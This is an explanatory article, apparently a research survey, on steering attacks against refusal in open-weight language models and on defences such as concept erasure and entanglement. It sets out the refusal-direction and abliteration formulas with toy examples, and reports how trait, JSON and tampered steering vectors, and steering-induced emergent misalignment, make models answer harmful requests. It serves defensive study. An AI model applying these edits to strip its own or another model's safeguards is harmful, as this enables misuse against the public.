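# Erasing or entangling harmful concepts inside generative models as a defence against steering attacks

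## How a change along one direction can switch off refusal

Developers of generative AI models train them to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material. A steering attack gets round that training by changing the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. Changing them along a single direction is often enough to make the model answer requests it used to refuse. Filters on a chatbot's input and output offer some protection, but they don't protect an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and edit. Researchers have therefore looked for defences inside the model itself. Some try to erase a harmful concept from it. Others entangle harmful and harmless inputs by training the model so that the two overlap along the direction an attacker would use, while it still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

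### Activations and the residual stream

The language models in this literature are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a step called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

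h after the layer = h before the layer + attention update + MLP update

This running vector is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written h. Layers only add to the stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that layers communicate by writing features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read. The model uses the final activation to choose the next token.

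### Concepts as directions

A vector of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept. In the textbook example, subtracting the word vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gives a result close to "man" minus "woman", so one vector captures the difference of gender. The general claim that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, an activation has a position along thousands of directions at once, and training has tied many of those directions to features of the input. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the same idea as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present.

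Researchers dispute how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, including a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened it, the model's output turned to the bridge. Lee and colleagues warn that a result for one model, layer and dataset need not carry over to another, but a steering attack needs only one concept in one model to be roughly linear.

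### The formulas

Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe steering as a pipeline with two steps: identify how the model represents a concept, then use that to change its activations or weights. For refusal, the usual way to identify the direction is to run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, record the activations at one layer and token position, and subtract the averages:

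r = (mean of h over harmful prompts) − (mean of h over harmless prompts)

This is the difference in means. Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector, r̂, which is the estimate of the refusal direction. The method is still in use, for example in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), where the two groups are refused and non-refused prompts.

One way to steer is to add a vector v, with a number α setting the strength and the sign:

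h → h + αv

With v = r̂, a positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α pushes it away. The alternative is to remove the component along r̂ altogether:

h → h − r̂r̂ᵀh

Here the number r̂ᵀh measures how far h extends along r̂. Multiplying it by r̂ and subtracting the result from h removes the activation's component along the refusal direction and leaves the components at right angles to it unchanged.

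Both operations require someone to intervene while the model runs. Abliteration makes the removal permanent by editing each matrix W that writes into the residual stream:

W → W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The edited matrix can no longer write along r̂. The stream is a sum of such writes, starting with the token's initial vector, so if no term in the sum has a component along r̂, the total has none either. Every layer then receives exactly the input it would have received from removal at run time, and the two attacks produce the same model behaviour. (The edit has to cover the initial token vectors and any constant terms as well.)

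### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first measures how harmful the request is, and the second measures how much it concerns chemistry. A later layer triggers a refusal whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2. Activations average (4, 2) on harmful prompts and (0, 2) on harmless prompts, so the difference in means is r = (4, 0) and the unit vector in that direction is r̂ = (1, 0).

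A harmful request at (5, 1) triggers a refusal because its harm coordinate, 5, is above the threshold of 2. Adding −4r̂ moves the request to (1, 1), below the threshold, so the model no longer refuses. Removing the component along r̂ also stops the refusal, by moving the request to (0, 1). The weight edit gives (0, 1) too, because it prevents every layer from writing to the harm coordinate. The chemistry coordinate stays at 1 in all three cases, so the layers that compose the answer can still use it. Steering can also cause a refusal. Adding 4r̂ moves a harmless request from (1, 1) to (5, 1), and the model refuses it.

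Addition shifts every prompt by the same amount, so an extreme request at (7, 1) moves to (3, 1) and the model still refuses it. Removal sets every prompt's harm coordinate to zero, however large it was, but this switches off refusal only if zero is on the compliant side of the threshold. If harmless prompts averaged −4 on the harm coordinate, harmful ones averaged 0, and the threshold was −2, removal would make the model refuse everything. Some later versions of the attack correct for this offset.

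The estimate can also be inaccurate. Suppose the attacker's harmful prompts are mostly about chemistry and the harmless ones are not, so the averages are (4, 3) and (0, 0). Then r̂ = (0.8, 0.6), and removing it takes the request at (5, 1) to (1.32, −1.76). This switches off refusal but also moves the chemistry coordinate from 1 to −1.76. Real models have thousands of unlabelled coordinates, and a careless choice of prompts can do this kind of damage.

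### The founding experiment

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that real chat models behave much like the toy one. For each of 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, they computed differences in means at many layers and token positions and kept the best-performing candidate direction. They then removed it from the residual stream at every layer and every token. Llama-3 8B went from refusing 95% of harmful test requests to refusing 1%. Adding the direction instead made models refuse harmless requests.

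After the weight edit, scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics stayed close to the originals, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, dropped consistently. Some TruthfulQA questions touch on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, topics close to those that chat models tend to refuse.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the direction by rules of thumb, and that they call it the "refusal direction" because of its effect, without having established what it means. The effect of removing it also varies. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues removed the direction from Llama-2 7B, and the model still refused about 20% of 520 harmful requests. A single direction may also not fully account for refusal, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*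 (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

Later work also qualifies the claim that nothing else changes. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares original and abliterated versions of two models on a decision task in which the originals made 10,800 decisions without a single refusal. Because there were no refusals to remove, the several differences between the versions had to be side effects. The edited Gemma model expressed less confidence than its original and the edited Qwen model expressed more, which tests of knowledge and arithmetic would not detect.

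Some newer models resist refusal removal better than their predecessors. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open models, using the same search budget and 972 held-out harmful prompts. After direction-based removal, the newer releases retained between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than their predecessors. With an optimisation-based edit that does not rely on a refusal direction, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only the increase in retained refusal for the OLMo family after direction-based removal was distinguishable from run-to-run variation under both of Young's statistical models. The attack remains possible despite better safety training, but its effectiveness depends heavily on the model and the method.

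### Two meanings of "harmful concept"

Erasing a harmful concept can mean removing either the signal that a request is harmful, which the model needs in order to refuse, or the harmful knowledge itself, such as how to make a nerve agent.

Formal methods of concept erasure stop simple classifiers from reading a concept out of a model's activations. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a J.P. Morgan Chase paper on a defence of the same name, points out that applying these methods to refusal would remove the refusal itself, which is what the attacker wants. If the harmful knowledge is successfully erased instead, an attacker who switches off refusal gets a model that complies but can provide little harmful information.

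Abliteration leaves a model's knowledge largely unchanged. Young reports an earlier study in which removing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while capability, as measured by a security task, rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. The danger of an abliterated model therefore depends on what it learned before the edit.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations cluster by whether the instruction is harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. To test whether the difference was causal, the researchers appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness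 direction flipped the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", even though the same steering makes a model refuse harmless instructions without the appended question.

*HARC* (2026) likewise finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles at the layer where they separate most. It also describes a jailbreak prompt that suppresses the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal intact. This makes the difference in means harder to interpret, because harmful prompts are usually also the ones a model refuses. The two groups of prompts therefore differ in both respects, and the estimated direction can mix them. The separation is somewhat reassuring for defenders, since a model that has stopped refusing may still represent a request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues found that even in base models, which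 have had no safety training, activations on harmful and harmless prompts already differ along the refusal direction. Safety training seems to attach refusal to a distinction the model had already learned.

### Two senses of invariance

Defences against steering often aim for invariance, which can mean two different things. A representation is invariant to harmfulness if activations on harmful and harmless prompts follow the same distribution, at least along some direction. The difference in means then carries little information, so the attacker has little to remove. An output is invariant to a perturbation if the model gives the same kind of answer before and after the attack. The two groups of activations may still lie far apart, and the attacker may easily find the refusal direction, but removing it does not stop the refusals.

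The two-dimensional example can be adapted to show either kind of invariance. For invariance of the representation, we can place the harmful prompts at (0, 3) and (0, −3) in equal numbers and the harmless ones at (0, 0). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, but a rule that triggers refusal whenever the second coordinate is more than 2 away from zero still separates them perfectly. For invariance of the output, we can return to the original layout and add a third coordinate as a backup, which the attack leaves unchanged and which also triggers refusal when it exceeds 2. Removing r̂ then does not switch off refusal, although r̂ was easy to find.

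A defender can make representations invariant only up to a point. If the activations for all tokens at some layer followed the same distribution on harmful and harmless prompts, later layers would have no basis for refusing one group and answering the other. Entangling therefore has to be partial, hiding the difference from the attacker's estimate while leaving it available to the model. A defender can also aim for invariant outputs by training refusal to survive the removal of one estimated direction. Brugere and colleagues object that this ties the protection to that estimate, and the attacker can make another from different prompts or at a different layer or token position. A model that refuses everything or writes gibberish with or without the attack also has invariant outputs, but it is useless.

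### Who can mount these attacks

To add vectors to a model's activations, an attacker must hold the weights or control the software that runs the model, so someone typing into a hosted chatbot cannot do it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has both. An operator who serves a model to others can steer it at run time without changing the stored weights.

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) sort attacks by the access they need. Removing a direction at run time requires the ability to record and modify activations. Automated abliteration tools, which search for the most effective edit, need to read and rewrite the weights. The paper considers an adaptive attacker, who knows which defence the developer applied and can adjust to it, but does not have the original, undefended model and does not fine-tune the defended one.

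Brugere and colleagues let the attacker use unlimited offline computing and choose any layer and strength, but they exclude harmful fine-tuning. The defender can act only once, before release. Providers of hosted models can monitor use, limit request rates and revoke access, but nobody can recall a file that people have already copied. Brugere and colleagues also test one attack that edits nothing, the prefill attack, which supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

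Excluding fine-tuning is a real restriction, because anyone who can edit a model's weights can also retrain them. A good result under these rules is evidence only about edits that need few resources, which Young puts at a few hundred prompts and a single GPU. Such edits are still worth defending against because, as Muhamed and colleagues note, public sites already host thousands of models with their refusals removed.

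### Reading an attack success rate

Most experiments mainly report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers. Methods of counting these answers vary in accuracy. The simplest searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Young collects figures for agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect: 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for the automatic judge WildGuard, and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges. In the new experiments, which used WildGuard, keyword counts differed from the judge's by an average of 7 percentage points per model and were not consistently higher or lower.

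A more serious problem is that a defence can bring the attack success rate close to zero by making the model useless, so that it produces nonsense or refuses every request. Brugere and colleagues found this repeatedly when they retrained published defences and attacked them. One defended version of Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests. A version of Gemma-2-2B with a different defence had a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of its responses addressed the question.

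To catch such cases they measure four other things beside harm. Coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that answer the question asked. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. General ability is accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, relative to the undefended model. They multiply these into one score:

(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU ÷ original MMLU)

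Because the score uses the lowest of the three behavioural measures, fluent prose cannot make up for constant refusals. The effect on rankings is large. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, a defence called AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal, cut average harm across five attacks from roughly 0.50 to about 0.06. But only about half of the defended model's responses were coherent or to the point, and it lost some general ability, so its combined score was 0.416, below the undefended model's 0.471.

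The formula reflects a judgement about how to trade safety against usefulness, and someone mainly worried about catastrophic misuse might weight harm more heavily. Averaging harm over five attacks rewards a defence for blocking most of them, even if one gets through every time. A real attacker can try all five and keep the one that works, so the maximum harm is a better guide to what an adaptive attack would achieve.

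## Steering vectors that weaken safety by accident or through tampering

The attackers described so far aimed to remove refusal. Most people who steer language models have other aims, such as more direct answers, a particular tone, or output in a fixed format. Steering suits them because it needs no retraining and can be switched off. Several studies, most of them from 2026, found that vectors made for such purposes can also make a model answer harmful requests. Users also download ready-made vectors, or the example texts for computing them, from public sites, so an attacker could tamper with these files to cause the same effect deliberately.

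### An audit of six models

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3B to 32B. They made vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, using multiple-choice questions with one answer that showed the trait and one that didn't. Each vector was the average difference in activations between the two answers, which is the difference in means again, with a trait in place of harmfulness. They then gave each steered model 100 harmful requests, either plainly or with one of two simple jailbreaks, an instruction not to apologise or add disclaimers, or an instruction to open with an agreeable sentence.

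Attack success rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the trait and the model. In the paper's leading example, Qwen 14B answered 4% of harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness, a trait with no obvious connection to refusal. Adding a simple jailbreak raised this to 80%.

The 42% is far from typical. Steering without a jailbreak usually changed attack success by less than 15 points, and for Qwen 14B the average change across all traits and strengths was 3.3 points. The large effects mostly came from combining steering with a jailbreak, where some traits often added more than 30 points. Tests of general ability would not reliably have revealed the problem. On Qwen 14B, the three vectors the researchers checked changed MMLU scores by at most 3.2 points and left scores on a factual quiz unchanged.

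### Why an unrelated trait affects refusal

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap between the steering vector v and the refusal direction r̂. They measure it by cosine similarity:

cos(v, r̂) = r̂ᵀv ÷ (length of v)

The value is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A trait vector with a negative value pushes the model away from refusing, whatever else it does.

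The two-dimensional example shows how this could work. Suppose a user wants a model to talk more about chemistry and computes the steering vector (−2, 3), where the −2 is an accident of the example texts. The vector moves a harmful request from (5, 1) to (3, 4), and the model still refuses because the harm coordinate, 3, is above the threshold of 2. A jailbreak whose wording lowers the harm coordinate by 2 would also fail on its own, because it moves the request only to (3, 1). Together, they move the request to (1, 4), and the model answers. Steering can therefore reduce a safety margin without visibly affecting refusals until someone uses a jailbreak.

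To test the idea, Li and colleagues checked how closely each vector's overlap tracked its effect on attack success. Under the jailbreak that asks for an agreeable opening, overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. It explained only 2% in Qwen 3B, but 88% in that model under the other jailbreak. Nine vectors per model is a small sample, but the pattern recurs across models and jailbreaks. A vector that pointed towards refusal also made Qwen models refuse more harmless requests.

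A correlation can't settle the cause, so the researchers removed the overlapping component from each vector before steering with it:

v → v − r̂r̂ᵀv

Cleaning the vector resembles the removal attack, but it changes only the vector and leaves the model's own refusal signal intact. In the toy example, the cleaned vector is (0, 3), the jailbroken request ends at (3, 4), and the model refuses. In the real models, cleaning reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25%, except in Qwen 3B, where the reduction was 11%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers may rebuild the component that cleaning removed. Overlap with the usual refusal direction is therefore a good warning sign, but it directly accounts for only a minor part of the damage.

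Other evidence also suggests that overlap with the refusal direction is not the whole explanation. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to models that had refused every test request, and harmful compliance rose to between 1% and 13%. They also steered Llama-3.1 8B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into directions tied to recognisable topics. Of 1,000 features, 817 broke refusal on at least one of 100 harmful requests, though the average success rate was only 4.6%. The features that broke refusal had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. The researchers think that steering interferes with the layers in which refusal takes shape.

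Both explanations may be right. Vectors for human traits can consistently weaken refusal, while a large enough push in almost any direction can occasionally disrupt it. The second failure is hard to screen for because the most harmful feature that Korznikov and colleagues found worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, and success in one category of harm poorly predicted success in another.

### Learning which direction to remove

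The weak result from cleaning left open whether a vector's harm to safety could be separated from its intended effect. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) searched for a better direction to subtract than the known refusal direction. They looked for one whose removal from the steering vector restores refusal of harmful requests, while requiring that the steered behaviour stay close to the original and that the model not refuse more harmless requests.

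They tested the method on vectors for three traits, with plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. Average attack success was as follows:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

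The two removal methods differ more in the worst cases. On Llama, the most damaging combination of trait and jailbreak reached 51.2% with the original vector, 51.4% after removing the refusal direction, and 8.3% after removing the learned direction. The cleaned vectors kept between 88% and 113% of their intended effect on average, and the improvement also held for three jailbreaks that the search had not used.

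When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints in a test on Llama, attack success fell slightly further, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points. With the constraints in place, removing one direction undid most of the harm, so steering doesn't inevitably weaken safety. The learned direction also worked much better than the difference in means, which is a problem for defenders who protect only the latter.

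### Damage from a developer's own steering

The developer of a hosted model may already have steered it, even if users can't. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Steering Externalities* with two vectors that a developer might reasonably use.

The first vector, for compliance, is meant to reduce needless refusals. On Llama-3 8B it cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, but raised the share of 400 harmful requests the model answered from 2% to 38.5%. This is not very surprising, because the researchers computed the vector by contrasting refusals with compliant answers. The second vector makes the model write in JSON, a structured data format, and has nothing to do with safety. On Llama-2 7B it raised the share of valid JSON outputs from 61% to 74%, and harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%. An automated jailbreak succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered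 Llama-2, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's token probabilities most at the start of the answer, where the first tokens usually determine whether the model refuses or helps. Starting the answer as a JSON object skips the usual apology, much as a prefill attack does. They also found that about 60% of harmful prompts had crossed to the harmless side in a plot of the activations, though this is weaker evidence because the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* reports that vectors for truthfulness and reasoning also weaken safety.

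Steering can also transfer the effects of bad training from one model to another. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on unsafe examples from one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this without changing the weights of the model they steered. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on insecure code, averaged the difference between the copy's activations and the original's, and added that average to the original's activations. On one set of harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5 32B gave coherent harmful answers to 1.6%, the fine-tuned copy to 21.7%, and the steered model to 57.5%. Steering did more damage than fine-tuning in all six models they tested.

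The comparison with fine-tuning is imperfect because the researchers amplified the vector. In a separate test on Qwen3.5 27B, the vector at its original size produced harmful answers only 0.3% of the time. Both test sets consist of direct harmful requests, so the results mainly measure loss of refusal, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment looked at answers to open-ended questions. The effect also depended on the training content. Vectors from bad medical or financial advice were harmful too, but vectors from secure fine-tuning had no comparable effect. Cao and colleagues argue that safety tests should cover the steering a developer deploys as well as the weights. Xiong and colleagues similarly advise developers to attack their own steered model before release, and again whenever the vector or its strength changes.

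### Tampered datasets

People who share steering vectors have few ways to establish trust. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited eight steering libraries and platforms and found no digital signatures or hash checks, which would let users confirm that a file is the one its maker published.

Such checks would not catch every kind of tampering. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, considered a malicious contributor who alters the example texts that users compute a steering vector from. They tested datasets for four harmless behaviours, such as answering in Spanish or in lower case, on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. With vectors computed from the tampered datasets, the models answered 20% to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with a clean vector at the same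 strength.

A careful user could easily miss this tampering. Recomputing the vector from the published texts gives exactly the vector supplied, because the tampering is in the texts themselves. Testing the vector on harmless prompts doesn't reveal the tampering either, since the advertised behaviour appeared about as often as with a clean vector. When the researchers asked a language model to audit the texts, it flagged only 17 of 960.

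Removing the refusal component worked much better against tampering than against accidental damage. On average, it closed about 82% of the gap in attack success between tampered and clean vectors, and it changed the advertised behaviour by at most 9 points. It probably worked better because the tampering targets exactly the direction that this method removes. The clean vectors were almost at right angles to the refusal direction, while the tampered ones pointed noticeably away from it.

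Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the contributor keeps the overlap below a limit to pass a screen. This attacker regained at most 9% of the lost effect in the one combination of model and behaviour they tested, but it still targeted the same refusal direction. The harmful features in *The Rogue Scalpel* had almost no overlap with that direction, so an attacker who optimised directly for harmful answers might find a vector that passes the screen and survives the cleaning.

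### Who controls the vector

Cleaning a steering vector helps users who want the model to keep refusing harmful requests. They can remove a learned direction from the vector, test the steered model on harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, and discard the vector if it fails. Finding the direction requires only a suitable set of prompts beyond the access that steering already requires.

A company that offers steering as a hosted service is in a harder position because its customers choose the vectors. It can clean or reject them before use, but it has to anticipate harmful vectors that look innocent. For example, Korznikov and colleagues used Goodfire's public steering service to strengthen a feature labelled "brand identity" in Llama-3.1 8B. At the service's default settings, the model wrote a scam email that it should have refused.

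An attacker who wants harmful answers from an open-weight model will leave out the cleaning step. The attacker also does not need a good estimate of the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues built steering vectors without one, using only the ability to steer a model and read its answers. On average, these vectors raised compliance with unseen harmful requests about fourfold compared with random steering. Compliance went from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3 7B, but the effect was much smaller on Qwen2.5 32B. Hiding the refusal direction from the difference in means may therefore not be enough to stop such an attacker.

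## Linear concept erasure and its limits as a defence

The mathematics of hiding a concept from a difference in means comes from fairness research. For example, an employer who sorts job applications with a language model may not want the model's activations to carry information about gender. Concept erasure can hide that information. Most of the exact results concern linear classifiers, which compute a score by multiplying the activation by a weight vector w and adding a constant. These results establish when the difference in means gives an attacker no direction to steer along, but not whether erasure makes the model safer.

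### One classifier after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. This gives a weight vector w.
2. Remove the component along w from every activation, using the same formula as the removal attack. The classifier now gives every input the same score.
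3. Train a new classifier on what remains and return to step 2. Stop when a new classifier can do no better than always guessing the more common class.

The nullspace is the set of vectors that the classifier scores as zero. One round is rarely enough because several directions can each encode part of a concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, using thousands of words with male or female associations. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Learning the directions from data made the erasure more effective. Ten rounds reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7%.

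INLP can discard a lot of unrelated information. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used it to erase parts of speech from BERT, an older language model. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by guessing. The paper's own method needed to remove only 17 dimensions. For a concept with two values, removing one dimension can be enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection along the difference in means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed other relationships between words less.

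### Why equal averages are enough

Belrose and colleagues showed why the difference in means matters so much. They proved that if every class has the same average activation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss function, and that the converse also holds. Convex losses include those commonly used to train linear classifiers.

One half of the proof assumes that harmful and harmless prompts have the same average activation. Any linear classifier then gives both groups the same average score, because the score of an average activation equals the average of the scores. With a convex loss, giving every prompt that average score would produce an average loss no higher than the classifier's. The classifier therefore does no better than a constant.

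For the other half of the proof, suppose the averages differ by r ≠ 0. At the best constant guess, the slope of the standard logistic loss with respect to w is −p(1 − p)r, where p is the share of harmful prompts. Moving w a small step along r therefore lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats the constant guess.

The restriction to convex loss matters because a linear score can still be informative when both groups have the same average. Suppose that harmless prompts all score 0 along some direction, while three quarters of harmful prompts score 1 and the rest score −3. Both groups average 0, yet a threshold at 0.5 catches 75% of harmful prompts without flagging any harmless ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks one group above the other.

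### The smallest edit that equalises the averages

Many edits would equalise the averages, including replacing every activation with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance, among edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to:

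h → h − r × [rᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) ÷ rᵀΣ⁻¹r]

Here μ is the average of all activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The fraction in brackets estimates how much of r the activation contains, accounting for this variation. The edit subtracts that much of r.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with four points, which we can label as two harmful and two harmless requests. The first coordinate is unrelated to harm. The second coordinate is the first plus 1 for a harmful request, and the first minus 1 for a harmless one.

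| Request | Original | Simple removal | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Harmful | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Harmless | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Harmless | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so r = (0, 2). Simple removal sets the second coordinate to zero. LEACE replaces it with the first coordinate, which keeps the part unrelated to harm. Both edits make the two groups identical, but the average squared change is 2 for simple removal and 1 for LEACE.

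Erasing a concept can also have little effect on other tasks in practice. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, linear classifiers could do no better than guess the person's gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What the attacker can still estimate

If harmful and harmless prompts have the same average activation, the true difference in means is zero. An attacker who estimates it from a few hundred prompts will still get a small nonzero vector, but that vector is sampling noise. Scaling it to unit length gives an arbitrary direction, and removing that direction should do little. As a control for another experiment, Belrose and colleagues removed random subspaces from every layer of LLaMA 7B, and the model predicted text as well as before.

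This protection applies only to the layer, token position and mix of prompts for which the defender equalised the averages. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender can be hidden across a whole dataset but still show in a subset, such as the biographies of nurses. The same could happen with harmfulness. Suppose harmful chemistry requests average 1 along some direction and harmless ones average −1, while for financial requests the signs are reversed. With equal numbers of each, the overall averages are equal, but an attacker who uses only chemistry prompts finds a difference of 2 between the harmful and harmless averages.

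### Erasing harmfulness can erase refusal

Erasing gender helps the employer, but erasing the signal behind refusal would help an attacker, as Brugere and colleagues point out. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that the attack, which removes the difference-in-means direction, is exactly the LEACE edit when the activations have zero mean and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so the two edits differ in practice, but both are designed to remove the same linear signal. Arditi and colleagues' removal of the refusal direction therefore gives some idea of how erasing that signal would affect a model's safety.

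LEACE differs from the attack mainly in that it moves activations to the overall average instead of to zero. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, harmful prompts averaged 4 on the harm coordinate, harmless prompts averaged 0, and the model refused above 2. If the two coordinates vary independently, LEACE gives every request the same harm coordinate. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in the data, that value is 2 and the model answers everything. Slightly more harmful prompts would raise it above 2, and the model would refuse everything.

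Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, but erasing just one of them can still undermine refusal. Erasing the refusal signal removes what triggers refusal, and erasing the harmfulness signal removes a likely input to it. A defence has to leave the later layers another way to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is why INSEP, for example, reduces separability while training the model to keep refusing.

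### Hiding a direction and making the model ignore it

Suppose a developer has solved this problem, and the model refuses correctly although the averages are equal. The refusal direction is now hidden, meaning that the attacker's estimate of r is only noise. The model may still not be insensitive to the direction. Insensitivity means that adding any usable amount of a vector v leaves the decision to refuse unchanged:

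decision(h + αv) = decision(h)

In the first section's example of equal averages, harmful prompts lie at (0, 3) and (0, −3) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Suppose the model refuses when the first coordinate plus the absolute value of the second exceeds 2. It refuses every harmful prompt, since 0 + 3 is more than 2, and the difference in means is zero, so it gives an attacker no direction to steer along. But an attacker who subtracts 4 from the first coordinate lowers the total to −1, and the model answers. If the rule used only the second coordinate, this attack would have no effect.

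An attacker can get such a direction without estimating it from the protected layer. They might take it from an undefended earlier version of the model or from an earlier layer, or find it with a search guided by the model's answers, like the one Korznikov and colleagues used.

LEACE gives some protection against steering. If someone adds αr to an activation just before the edit, the bracketed fraction rises by exactly α, so the edit removes the added vector. If they add a different vector there, the edit removes only the part that its formula attributes to r. The edit doesn't affect vectors added after it, so anyone who controls the software can add the vector one layer later. They can also delete the edit if it is a separate step.

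Later attention steps also partly undo an earlier change by reading from token positions that the change did not touch. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) therefore intervenes after the final layer.

A natural response is to erase the concept at every layer, as Belrose and colleagues did for parts of speech in a procedure they call concept scrubbing. It fits LEACE at the first layer, passes the edited activations to the next, and repeats this through the last layer. It works in order because each edit changes what later layers receive. Scrubbing raised LLaMA 13B's prediction error from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text, while random erasure of the same size did not change it. A predictor that uses only token frequencies scores 2.90.

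Harmfulness is a much narrower concept than part of speech, so scrubbing it might damage the model's general ability less. But it would also remove the linear signal for refusal from every layer. A full defence needs later layers that can still detect harm through features that an attacker cannot easily manipulate.

### What survives linear erasure

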